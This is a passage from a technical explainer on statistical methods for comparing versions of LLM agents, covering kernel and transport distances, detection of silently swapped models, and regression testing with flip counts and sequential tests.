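where $X$ is a run of the old version and $Y$ a run of the new one. The functions come from a class defined by a *kernel* $k$, which measures the similarity of two trajectories as an inner product of their features. With this class, the squared MMD depends only on average similarities,

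$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent runs. If the distance is $1 - k$, this equals $\Delta$. It is also the squared distance between the versions' average features, so its true value can never be negative.

A kernel is *characteristic* if the MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are equal. For a choice among a fixed set of actions, a kernel that equals 1 when two actions are the same and 0 when they differ is characteristic. Some valid kernels are not. For example, with a kernel computed only from the share of each action, the MMD is 0 between an old version that always does L P R M and a new one that always does L R P M.

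Raj and colleagues warn that edit distance $d$ may not produce a valid kernel, even after the usual conversion to a similarity, $e^{-\lambda d}$. They use the *global alignment kernel* instead. Edit distance depends only on the alignment that needs the fewest edits, while this kernel sums $e^{-\lambda c}$ over all alignments of the two sequences, where $c$ is the cost of each alignment. The kernel is valid under mild conditions, and a program can compute it with a table like the one for edit distance.

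### What signature tests miss

The *signature MMD* uses the signature kernel, so it measures the distance between the two versions' average signatures. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (Alden, Horvath and Issa, 2025) shows that a test based on this distance can miss real differences with a limited number of paths.

They simulated pairs of random processes that differed in known ways and tested 128 paths from each, allowing 5% false alarms. The table shows how often the test missed the difference.

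| Difference between the processes | Missed at first | Adjustment | Missed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks with volatility 0.2 and 0.3 | 85.8% | Multiply the values by 3 | 6.6% |
| Two models of changing volatility | 90.2% | Multiply the values by 5.5 | 0.0% |
| Mixtures with similar averages and spread at the end but different skewness | 94.6% | Standardise, add a delayed copy of the path and apply a second kernel | 28.8% |

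The random walks show why this happens. Neither tends to rise or fall, so their average first-level terms are equal and add only noise to the comparison. The difference in volatility first appears at the second level, but the higher-level terms are small for these paths. Multiplying the values by 3 gives those terms more weight.

Scaling alone didn't help for the mixtures. More data always helps eventually, but the test can need a lot of it. With two random walks in each path and no scaling, the test still missed 76.1% of differences when it had 256 paths from each process.

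Leaving out self-comparisons matters less for a test than for an estimate of $\Delta$, because the data used to calibrate the test have the same bias. In the random-walk example, including self-comparisons reduced the misses from 85.8% to 72.6%.

The false alarm rate stayed near 5% at every scale Alden and colleagues tried. It would rise if a developer tried many scales on the same episodes and reported the most significant result. Alden and colleagues therefore choose the settings on one part of the data and run the test on the rest.

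These simulations used numerical processes, not agents, and agents' long episodes may need scaling down rather than up. Either way, a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions behave the same. To find out what a test can detect, the developer can edit a copy of the old version's episodes, for example by removing the policy check from one in ten, and measure how often the test detects the change.

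### Detecting a silently changed model

A provider might save money by silently replacing a model with a cheaper one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing which tools a model chooses. The model is given an ordinary request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could do it equally well. Different models tend to choose different tools.

The test uses 20 requests that offer a choice of tools, and sends each one 50 times to a trusted copy of the model and 50 times to the service under suspicion. It randomises the order of the tools and gives their descriptions similar lengths, so that order and length don't drive the choice. It records only which tool was chosen, with separate categories for malformed calls and answers without a tool. The statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the same-or-different kernel, which reduces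 to the sum of squared differences between the two sets of choice frequencies. A permutation test then shuffles the "trusted copy" and "service" labels within each request.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. With five answers per request instead of 50, it distinguished only 66% of the open-weight pairs.

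Two existing tests based on the model's text also distinguished all 630 pairs, but they raised more false alarms when a provider added hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues added each of three system prompts to five models without changing their weights. Their test flagged one of the 15 cases, while the text-based tests flagged ten and eight. Their test's one false alarm came from a small model whose tool-call format changed under a longer prompt.

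This insensitivity to prompts is useful for identifying a model but limits what the test can show about an agent. For example, if a hidden system prompt told the refund agent to stop checking the policy, the test is designed not to detect the change as long as preferences among equivalent tools stayed the same. A positive result also does not prove that the provider swapped the model, since other changes in how the provider serves the model can affect tool choice.

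A partial replacement is harder to detect. If the provider still serves the original model for half the requests, the difference in choice frequencies halves and its square falls to a quarter. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini for half the requests, the test no longer detected the change. An update that a provider releases to a few users at a time is harder to detect for the same reason.

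At typical prices, a full test of 1,000 requests costs less than a dollar. A developer who worries about silent updates could store a set of answers now and compare later answers with them. For models sold through a reseller, the original company's service can provide a trusted copy for comparison.

### Disagreement that accumulates over turns

The averages within a version treat each episode as a whole, so they don't show when the version's runs become unpredictable. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that does. The same agent continues twice, independently, from one history $h$, and a language model compares the meaning of the two actions at each turn. The distance $d$ is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise.

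*Recursive Semantic Divergence* adds up these distances over all future turns, giving less weight to later ones:

$$U(h,h) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a_t'),$$

where $a_t$ and $a_t'$ are the actions of the two continuations at turn $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The definition is recursive because two continuations that have reached different histories $h$ and $h'$ have a divergence equal to the expected disagreement now plus $\gamma$ times the expected divergence one turn later:

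$$U(h,h') = \mathbb{E}\,d(a,a') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,U(h_{\text{next}}, h'_{\text{next}}).$$

After L, the old refund agent checks the policy and then pays with probability 0.9, or pays and then checks with probability 0.1. Two continuations therefore choose different first actions in 18% of cases. If the judge counts these as contradictions, the first turn contributes 0.18 to $U$. When the first actions differ, the second ones do too, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the second turn contributes $0.9 \times 0.18$. Both continuations then send the same message, which adds nothing, so $U = 0.342$. After L P, the agent's remaining actions are certain and $U = 0$, so the unpredictability comes from the decision after the lookup.

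The distance from a history to itself is positive here whenever the agent's future actions can disagree, whereas an ordinary distance would always be 0. A low value limits how varied the next action can be. If $U$ is below 0.25, one group of equivalent actions has a probability of at least $1 - 2U$, which is 80% when $U = 0.1$. This assumes that the judge sorts actions into consistent groups.

Rerunning the agent from every history would take a lot of computation, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of recorded runs to estimate $U$ from the history alone. They used the estimate as a reward to make agents more consistent. They measured the divergence directly for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using eight runs per task. This training reduced the divergence from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, but left it almost unchanged on the successor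 to *τ-bench*, where it went from 0.873 to 0.875.

More consistent behaviour can also be worse. On one task in the second benchmark, the trained agent's progress varied less from run to run, but its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 because it failed more regularly.

Abichandani and colleagues compare runs of one agent, so their measure corresponds to $W$. To compare two versions, a developer could start both from the same history, compute the divergence between them in the same way, and subtract the divergence between each version's own runs. But the measure pairs actions by turn number. If the agent makes an extra lookup at the start of one run, all later actions in that run are paired with the wrong ones, so a single harmless step can count as disagreement for the rest of the episode.

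## When decisions are made: distances between processes

Two versions of an agent can produce nearly the same set of finished trajectories and still differ in how early the outcome becomes clear. For example, it may be possible to predict how an episode will end from the first step of one version, but not until the last step of the other.

Suppose both versions of the refund agent approve a borderline request in half of their runs. Each version first logs a score between 0 and 1 for how well the request fits the policy, and then pays or refuses. The old version logs 0.51 in the runs that end in a refund and 0.49 in the others. The new version always logs 0.50. A supervisor who reads the score before the agent acts can predict the old version's decision, but the score doesn't help predict the new version's.

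### Couplings that do not look ahead

The Wasserstein distance applies to whole trajectories as well as to single actions. If each step is a number, the distance between two trajectory distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_t - y_t|.$$

The minimum is over all couplings $\pi$ of the two versions' trajectories.

For the refund agents, let the first number be the score minus 0.5, and let the second be +1 for a refund and −1 for a refusal. With $e = 0.01$, the old version produces $(e, 1)$ or $(-e, -1)$, and the new one produces $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, each with probability one half. The best coupling pairs refunds with refunds and refusals with refusals. The paired outcomes then differ only in score, by $e$, so the distance is 0.01.

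This coupling pairs runs using information from later steps. When the new version logs 0.50, its outcome is not yet determined, but the score in the paired old run already depends on that outcome. A coupling is *causal* from the new version to the old if, given the new version's steps up to time $t$, its later steps give no further information about the old version's step $t$. A *bicausal* coupling is causal in both directions. The *adapted Wasserstein distance*, or *nested distance*, has the same formula as $W$ but allows only bicausal couplings.

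Under a bicausal coupling, the old version's score cannot depend on the new version's outcome. After a score of 0.51, the old version always pays, while the new one pays half the time, so their outcomes disagree in half the pairs. Each disagreement adds 2, for an average of 1. The average is also 1 after a score of 0.49, so the adapted distance is $1 + e$, or 1.01.

*Fundamental Properties of Process Distances* (Backhoff Veraguas, Beiglböck and colleagues, 2018) uses this example with $e = 1/n$. As $n$ grows, the processes with a hint get closer to each other, but each stays more than 1 away from the process without a hint. Under the adapted distance, even the faintest hint therefore counts as full information. If the supervisor's screen shows scores to only one decimal, the developer should round them before computing the distance.

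The difference can cost money. Suppose a refund on this request would cost the company €50, and handing the case to a colleague after the first step costs €10. With the old version, the supervisor hands over only the runs with a score of 0.51, which costs €5 per run on average. With the new version, handing over every run costs €10 per run, and letting every run continue costs €25 per run on average. The update doubles the lowest achievable average cost, although the refund rate stays the same.

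### Working backwards through a tree

A program can compute the adapted distance from the last step to the first, without searching through all bicausal couplings at once. Let $V_t$ be the distance still to come after a pair of partial histories, with $V_T = 0$. Then

$$V_t(x_{1:t}, y_{1:t}) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|x_{t+1} - y_{t+1}| + V_{t+1}(x_{1:t+1}, y_{1:t+1})\big],$$

where $x_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ steps and $\pi$ now couples only the next step of each version, given its own history. The adapted distance is $V_0$.

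Suppose both versions now log 0.51 and 0.49 equally often. After 0.51, the old version pays with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.6. After 0.49, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. The program starts with the payments. If both versions have logged 0.51, their payment probabilities differ by 0.3 and each mismatch adds 2, so the remaining distance is 0.6. The table gives the result for every pair of scores.

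| Old version's score | New version's score | Gap between scores | Distance still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The program then couples the scores. Pairing equal scores gives the smallest average total, so the adapted distance is 0.6. The ordinary distance is only 0.006, because moving a probability of 0.3 between scores that are 0.02 apart makes the two distributions equal. The adapted distance is large because the old version's score predicts the outcome much better than the new version's.

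Each pair of partial histories requires its own small optimisation. If both versions have three possible actions at each of ten steps, each version has $3^9$ histories before the last step, which gives about 387 million pairs. In *Nested Sinkhorn Divergence To Compute The Nested Distance*, Pichler and Weinhardt (2021) add a term to each optimisation that favours spread-out couplings, so that a fast iterative method can solve it. The result is an approximation, and it is positive even for identical processes unless the developer corrects for this.

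### Stopping and control

The adapted distance limits how much an update can change the result of the best intervention. Let $v(P)$ be the best average result that a supervisor can achieve with a version whose trajectories have distribution $P$. For many problems of stopping and control,

$$|v(P) - v(Q)| \le L \cdot AW(P,Q),$$

where $AW$ is the adapted distance and $L$ depends on the decision problem but not on the two versions. Bontorno and Hou (2025), in *Nested Optimal Transport Distances*, list optimal stopping, investment and risk reduction among the problems for which such a bound holds under mild conditions.

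Suppose the supervisor has a good stopping rule for the old version and wants to use it on the new one. At each step, the supervisor draws a matching history of the old version from the coupling and stops when the rule would stop on that history. This works only if the draw requires no knowledge of what the new version does later, which a bicausal coupling guarantees. The result then changes by at most $L$ times the average gap between the paired trajectories.

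In the refund example, changing the outcome from −1 to +1 raises the cost from €0 to €50, so $L$ is €25 per unit. For the version that always logs 0.50, the bound is €25.25 and the actual change is €5. The ordinary distance would give €0.25, which is less than the actual change. The bound can be loose, so a large adapted distance does not show that an update affects a particular supervisor. However, Backhoff Veraguas and colleagues cite a result that whenever the adapted distance is positive, the best values differ for some decision problem.

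Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of functions of the trajectory, does not offer the same protection. As $e$ shrinks, the old version's average of any bounded continuous function approaches the new version's. Backhoff Veraguas and colleagues prove that no collection of such averages can determine whether processes converge in the adapted distance. Higher-rank signatures, an extension of path signatures, do take the flow of information into account, according to *A Probabilistic View on the Adapted Wasserstein Distance* (Beiglböck, Pflügl and Schrott, 2024).

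The supervisor may also know more than the record contains. Two processes with the same distribution can have different stopping values if one reveals more, so Beiglböck and colleagues work with processes that carry additional information at each step. For an agent, this information could be written reasoning that the supervisor reads but the log of tool calls omits. A distance computed from the log alone would not reflect a change in how much that reasoning reveals.

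### Why plain samples fail

The probabilities were known in the examples above, but a developer usually has only recorded runs. Using these runs directly can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. *Estimating Processes in Adapted Wasserstein Distance* (Backhoff, Bartl and colleagues, 2021) explains why. If the recorded values vary continuously, no two runs share the same first value. Each first value in the sample then has exactly one continuation, so it seems to determine the rest of the run.

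Suppose the scores of both refund agents also vary randomly in their later decimals. Every score in the new version's sample is then unique and seems to determine the outcome, although it doesn't actually predict it. Every coupling of two such samples is bicausal, so the calculation returns the ordinary distance. With many runs, the developer gets about 0.01 instead of 1.01.

Free text causes the same problem, because two runs rarely produce identical messages. Tool names repeat much more often, so plain samples can work for them as long as each partial history occurs many times.

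Backhoff and colleagues solve the problem with a grid. They scale the values to between 0 and 1, divide that range into cells and replace each value with the centre of its cell. Runs that pass through the same cells then share a history, and their different continuations show how uncertain the future is. For $N$ runs of $T$ steps with one number per step, the cells have width $N^{-1/(T+1)}$. As $N$ grows, the adapted distance between this gridded sample and the true distribution goes to zero.

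The method can require a lot of data. With two steps and 1,000 runs, the cells are 0.1 wide, so scores of 0.51 and 0.53 fall into the same cell. Putting any two scores 0.02 apart into different cells requires 125,000 runs. With ten steps, halving the guaranteed error requires 2,048 times as many runs, even if similar histories have similar continuations.

Estimation is easier for a *Markov process*, in which the next step depends only on the current state. For this case, Bontorno and Hou describe a modified grid for which halving the error takes about four times as many runs, whatever the episode length. This may suit a simulated robot whose recorded state contains everything relevant, but not a log of tool names from a language-model agent, which can base its next call on everything it has read.

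### Recent work on computing and bounding the distance

Bontorno and Hou combine the grid with the backward recursion and process many pairs of histories in parallel, so their program runs much faster than earlier ones. They tested it by comparing Brownian motion, a continuous random walk often used to model prices, with a "fake" version. The fake paths look like real ones, but an early value reveals the final value exactly, so a trader could make a riskless profit. The adapted distance clearly separated the two processes, while the ordinary distance did not.

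Jiang and Lim (2025), in *A transfer principle for computing the adapted Wasserstein distance between stochastic processes*, derive an exact formula for this distance for a broad class of normally distributed processes in continuous time. They also show that, for certain processes with long memory, the best bicausal coupling drives both processes with the same noise. This is the method of common random numbers from the earlier comparison of seeds.

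Even without such a formula, shared noise gives an upper limit on the adapted distance. If a developer runs both versions step by step with the same fresh random numbers at each step, neither run can depend on the other's future. The average gap between the paired runs is then that upper limit, up to sampling error. Independent runs also give an upper limit, though usually a higher one.

Other bounds start from distances that ignore the flow of information. The total variation distance is the minimum probability, over all couplings, that two paired trajectories differ anywhere. In *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025) prove that, for episodes of $T$ steps, the minimum over bicausal couplings is at most $2T-1$ times as large. If the total variation distance is 0.001 and episodes have 50 steps, some bicausal coupling therefore makes at least 90%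 of pairs identical.

This bound is useful only when the versions are very similar. In the earlier example with 20 steps and a trajectory divergence of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.1. Multiplying by 39 gives a limit of 3.9, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. The bound is also uninformative for the versions that log 0.51 and 0.50, because their trajectories never match exactly.

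For distributions with smooth densities, Acciaio and colleagues bound the adapted distance by a constant times $W^{k/(k+1)}$, where $k$ is the number of derivatives the densities have. If $W = 0.01$, then $W^{k/(k+1)}$ is 0.1 for $k = 1$ and 0.025 for $k = 4$. Noisy robot positions might have smooth densities, but tool calls do not.

### Applications to learned agents

No published comparison of two versions of a learned agent appears to use the adapted distance. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* lists transport between whole trajectories at scale as an open problem. The closest work concerns *bisimulation metrics*, which computer scientists developed to check whether two systems behave alike. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) connects these metrics to bicausal couplings of Markov chains, with less weight on later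 steps.

*Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) estimates this distance from observed transitions, without knowing the chains' probabilities. For two chains of 100 states and an error of 0.1, its guarantee requires on the order of 200 million transitions from each chain, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance to train a policy to imitate an expert. The environment had five states arranged in a row and four actions, and the learner saw only the expert's movements between states. Training steadily reduced the distance to the expert, and the method did better than two existing ones when the expert acted partly at random. The experiment compared the learner with the expert rather than one version of the learner with another. The current program can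 handle at most a few hundred states. An agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million possible histories after five calls, so a developer would have to group these into far fewer states to use the program.

Bisimulation metrics also traditionally measure the gap between two states by their difference in reward. A developer who wants to compare behaviour has to choose another measure, such as the one used in the imitation experiment, which is 0 if the states are the same and 1 if they differ.

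If the developer knows how a supervisor can intervene and what each intervention costs, it is simpler to estimate the supervisor's lowest average cost under each version directly. The developer should choose the stopping rule on one half of the runs and measure its cost on the other half. Otherwise, a rule that overfits individual runs would appear to cost less than it does, because of the same false certainty that makes plain samples fail.

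## Regression tests for a model update

A behavioural distance measures how much an agent has changed, but before a release the developer also needs to know whether anything got worse. The most direct check is to run both versions on the same tasks and count the negative flips, the tasks that only the old version gets right.

### Counting flips

A *positive flip* is a task that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, the reverse of a negative flip. Suppose the old and new refund agents each attempt the same 200 tasks once.

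| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version succeeds** | 148 | 12 |
| **Old version fails** | 16 | 24 |

The success rate rises from 80% to 82%, because there are 16 positive flips and 12 negative ones. A developer who compares only the success rates sees a 2-point improvement and misses that the result got worse on 6% of the tasks.

The *negative flip rate* has two definitions. One divides the number of negative flips by the total number of tasks, which gives 12/200, or 6%. The other, used in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), divides by the number of tasks the old version got right, which gives 12/160, or 7.5%. *Backward trust compatibility* is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps, here 148/160, or 92.5%. It matters to users who have learned what they can rely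 on the agent to do.

*McNemar's test* checks whether the losses and gains differ by more than chance would explain. It leaves out the 172 tasks on which both versions had the same result. If the update did not change the success rate, each of the 28 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 16 would then be 0.57. This is the p-value, and it means the 2-point gain could easily be chance. In the earlier example with ten negative flips and two positive ones, the p-value is 0.04.

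The test cannot show that nothing got worse. With 50 negative and 50 positive flips, its p-value would be 1 even if the new version could no longer handle one whole type of request and had learned to handle another.

Researchers first studied flips in models that give one answer per input. Sheng and Lu trace the idea to *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, which Xie and colleagues extended to language models in 2021. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small addition to the new model, to reduce negative flips. A flip in an image classifier shows that the update changed something, because the classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time. Most agents vary from run to run, so a flip alone is not enough to show that the update had an effect.

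### Flips without an update

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, and a developer runs the same agent twice on 200 tasks. On average, the first run succeeds and the second fails on $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ of tasks. That is about 32 negative flips, more than twice as many as in the table. Backward trust compatibility is about 80%.

The number of chance flips depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks, even among agents with the same 80% success rate. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest produces no flips. One that always succeeds on 70%, always fails on 10% and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20% produces negative flips on 5% of tasks. A negative flip rate of 6% therefore means little until the developer knows how often the old version's results flip between repeated runs. McNemar's test remains valid because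 chance flips of an unchanged agent are equally likely in both directions.

Sheng and Lu avoid most of this problem by setting the temperature to 0 and comparing single answers. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 did not reduce the variation in scores for agents that work through long episodes.

A simple correction is to subtract the flip rate between two runs of the old version. If the old and new versions succeed on task $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, the expected result is the average over tasks of

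$$p_i(1-q_i) - p_i(1-p_i) = p_i(p_i - q_i),$$

which is 0 for an unchanged agent. However, gains can still cancel losses. If the old version succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and the new one succeeds always on half of them and 60% of the time on the other half, both flip rates are 16%.

To find such losses, the developer has to run each version several times on each task and compare the success rates task by task. Ten runs per version give only rough rates. If an unchanged agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of 200 tasks, about 16 tasks will show at least three fewer successes in the second set of ten runs than in the first. The developer should therefore rerun the tasks that seem to have got worse and judge them only on the new runs. The original runs exaggerate the drop, because the developer picked those tasks for their bad results.

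### A release test in six steps

A release test turns these comparisons into a decision. The developer makes the first four choices before seeing any results from the new version.

1. Freeze the tasks, the graders, the simulator and the settings of both versions.
2. List the properties that every release must have besides success. The refund agent must check the policy before it pays, and it must never refund more than the customer paid.
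3. Set a tolerated loss, the largest drop in success rate that would be acceptable, and a maximum violation rate for each property.
4. Choose the number of runs.
5. Run both versions, alternating between them.
6. Compute a 95% interval for the change in success rate and compare it with the tolerated loss.

Suppose the tolerated loss is 5 points. The release passes if the whole interval lies above −5 and fails if the whole interval lies below −5. If the interval contains −5, the result is inconclusive and the developer needs more runs or a human decision. An interval from −4 to −1 shows a real drop but passes because the drop is within the limit. For the update with 12 negative and 16 positive flips, the interval runs from −3.2 to 7.2 points, so the update also passes. With a tolerated loss of 2 points, the result would be inconclusive.

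Rule violations need to be counted separately from task success, since an agent can succeed while breaking a rule. If the new version never skips the policy check in 300 independent runs, the developer can be 95% confident that it skips the check less than 1% of the time. With only 30 runs and no violations, the same confidence would only put the rate below about 10%.

Bhardwaj's software library AgentAssay, published in March 2026, uses the same three verdicts. To test a single version, it compares a confidence interval for the success rate with a required minimum. If the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, the 95% interval after 50 runs is about 79% to 96%. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes 85%. After 200 runs the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the version passes.

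When comparing two versions, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen limit. The limit keeps tiny drops from blocking a release, but it weakens the test. If the true drop is exactly 10 points and the limit is 10, the observed drop falls below 10 in about half of all tests, however many runs the developer makes. Bhardwaj's claim that the test catches such a drop with 90% probability is therefore wrong. Many of the missed cases end as inconclusive rather than passes, so a person may still look at them.

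### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of runs and the developer wants to detect a fall to 80%. With $n$ independent runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

To limit false alarms to 5%, the test flags a drop only if it exceeds $1.645s$, where $s$ is the standard error of the measured drop. To be flagged 90% of the time, a true drop must exceed that threshold by $1.282s$, for a total of $2.926s$. Setting this equal to a true drop of 0.10 gives $n = 215$ runs per version, or 430 in total.

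Bhardwaj puts the requirement at about 100 runs in one place and 109 in another, but the paper's formula for two versions gives 215. If the developer already knew that the old version's rate was exactly 90%, 102 runs of the new version would be enough. In practice the old rate is also an estimate, with a standard error of 4.2 points after 50 runs.

Confirming that little has changed takes a similar number of runs. If both versions succeed 90% of the time and the tolerated loss is 10 percentage points, each version must be run 190 times for the update to pass the interval rule 90% of the time.

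Smaller drops take far more runs to detect, such as 4,188 per version for a fall from 90% to 88%. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario and considers this adequate for drops of 15 points or more. But with 30 runs per version, a fall from 90% to 75% would be statistically significant in slightly less than half of tests.

Pairing the two versions' results by task reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose each version attempts every task once, with negative flips on 12% of tasks and positive flips on 2%. The variance per task then falls from 0.25 to 0.13, and 112 tasks are enough to detect the 10-point drop.

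### Stopping early

Developers can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. But they cannot repeat an ordinary test after every run and stop at the first significant result, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*.

The test compares two success rates that the developer chooses beforehand, such as 90% (acceptable) and 80% (too low). It keeps a running total of the evidence for the lower rate. Each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.118$, because a success is less likely at 80% than at 90%. Each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693$, because a failure is twice as likely at 80%. With a 5% risk of rejecting a good version and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one, the version passes when the total falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$ and fails when it rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$.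 After ten successes and two failures, the total is 0.21 and testing continues. A version would fail the test if its first five trials were all failures, and pass if its first 20 were all successes.

The test takes about 54 runs on average, by Wald's approximation, if the true rate is 90% or 80%, and about 78 if it is midway between the two. Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for a true rate of 80%, but the formula in the same paper gives 54. Both figures are well below the 102 runs needed when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

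In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time, 78% fewer than the 100 runs of a fixed-size test. The agents succeeded in every run, so the total always reached the passing limit after the same number of steps. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs.

The error rates hold only if the runs are independent and all have the same chance of success. If the suite starts with its easiest tasks, the total may reach the passing limit before the hard ones begin, so the developer should draw tasks in random order. AgentAssay also offers a "warm start", which begins the total with evidence from earlier tests. This saves runs, but it counts an older version's results as evidence about the new one. By Bhardwaj's bound, a 5% error rate could rise to nearly 14% if the wrong evidence starts the total one unit from zero.

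### Fingerprints instead of pass or fail

A pass or fail grade reduces an episode to one bit. To get more information from each run, AgentAssay converts the trajectory into a *fingerprint* of 14 numbers. They cover the share of calls to each tool, the types of action, the length and branching of the episode, the length and complexity of the final output, errors and recoveries, and cost.

*Hotelling's test* then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions, $\bar f_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{new}}$. With $n$ runs of each, its statistic is

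$$T^2 = \frac{n}{2}\,(\bar f_{\text{old}} - \bar f_{\text{new}})^\top S^{-1} (\bar f_{\text{old}} - \bar f_{\text{new}}),$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how the features vary together between runs of the same version. For a single feature, this is the square of the usual $t$ statistic. With several features, changes that go against the normal pattern count for more. Suppose tool calls and tokens each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that long episodes have more of both. With 20 runs per version, a new version that averages 0.5 higher on both gives $T^2 = 2.6$. One that makes 0.5 more tool calls but uses 0.5 fewer tokens gives $T^2 = 50$.

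The test can therefore detect a change in how an agent works even when every run succeeds, but only if the change alters the averages of the recorded features. For example, the sequences L P R M and L R P M have the same tool shares, length and number of errors. If the new version pays before checking, the fingerprint does not reveal this unless the swap also changes the cost or the final message.

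AgentAssay also reduces the fingerprints to the few directions that explain 95% of their variation. If the old version checked the policy exactly once in every run, that feature has almost no variation, so the reduction may drop it even though a change in it would be especially easy to notice.

### What the 86% figure measures

Bhardwaj tested the library in 7,605 runs with five models and three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and code generation. The episodes were short, averaging 112 tokens for GPT-5.2, and the runs cost $227 in total. One experiment compared five testing methods on ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions each. The detection rate was 0% for methods based on pass or fail and 86% for the sequential test with fingerprints.

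This advantage is less clear than it sounds because the success rate stayed at 100% throughout. The pass/fail methods had no drop to detect, so they gave the right answer by their own standard. Bhardwaj counts the fingerprint results as detections of "subtle behavioral shifts" but does not say what had changed between the compared runs. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

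Detections are indistinguishable from false alarms without a known change. If both sets of runs came from the same version, 86% would be the false alarm rate. The figures also vary within the paper, which gives both 79% and 86% for fingerprints, and both 94% and 98% for the full system.

The full system saved 100% because it analysed stored trajectories and ran no agent. This works for checking whether recorded episodes broke a rule, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that a regression test needs fresh runs of the new version. Reusing stored runs of the old version can at best halve the cost, provided the environment has not changed since.

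AgentAssay already includes tools for a more informative experiment. They create altered agents by removing an instruction, rewording one, taking away a tool, swapping the model or shortening the context. A developer could use them to make three comparisons and report how often the test raises an alarm in each:

| Comparison | What an alarm means |
|---|---|
| The old refund agent with itself | A false alarm |
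| The old agent with one whose instructions use different words for the same rules | A change in behaviour that may be harmless |
| The old agent with one that lacks the instruction to check the policy | A regression, if the agent then skips the check |

A good test for change should raise few alarms in the top row, and a good test for regressions should also raise few in the middle row unless the rewording caused harm. Fingerprints alone can't separate the lower two rows, because they don't define which behaviour is bad. An alarm is a reason to read the episodes, but the decision to block a release should depend on the success rate and the required properties.

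### Testing on fewer tasks

Large test suites are expensive to run after every update. Bhardwaj proposes running most tests on a cheaper model that behaves similarly. This may work when the update is a new prompt, but if the update replaces the model, tests on the cheaper model may miss faults that only the new model has.

Another way is to run only some of the tasks. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, choose these tasks from the trajectories of earlier versions. Their study, published in September 2026, covers coding agents that fix real software bugs. The method has four steps:

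1. Group the tasks by how many earlier runs solved them.
2. Remove words from the trajectories that reveal the result, such as "passed", or identify the software project.
3. Convert each step into a text embedding. Combine the average, the spread, and the first, middle and last steps into one list of 3,840 numbers per trajectory.
4. In each group, pick the tasks whose lists are closest to the group's average, in proportion to the group's size.

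Ayyad and colleagues tested this on 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs. They used six runs of the agent OpenHands to study changes of model, and seven runs of five frameworks to study changes of agent framework. Both sets covered the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, from which they drew 1,000 artificial suites of 250 tasks each. They always used earlier runs to select the subset of tasks, then used that subset to estimate the success rates of later runs.

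The table shows the results for subsets of 10%, or about 25 tasks. The comparison method uses the same groups but picks tasks within them at random. The typical error is the median over the suites, and the largest error is the biggest in any later run of a suite. For random picks, the table gives the largest error for a typical draw and for an unlucky one at the 95th percentile.

| Change | Method | Typical error (points) | Largest error (points) |
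|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Random within groups | 5.0 | 9.6 (unlucky draw: 15.9) |
| Model | Closest to average | 4.3 | 8.6 |
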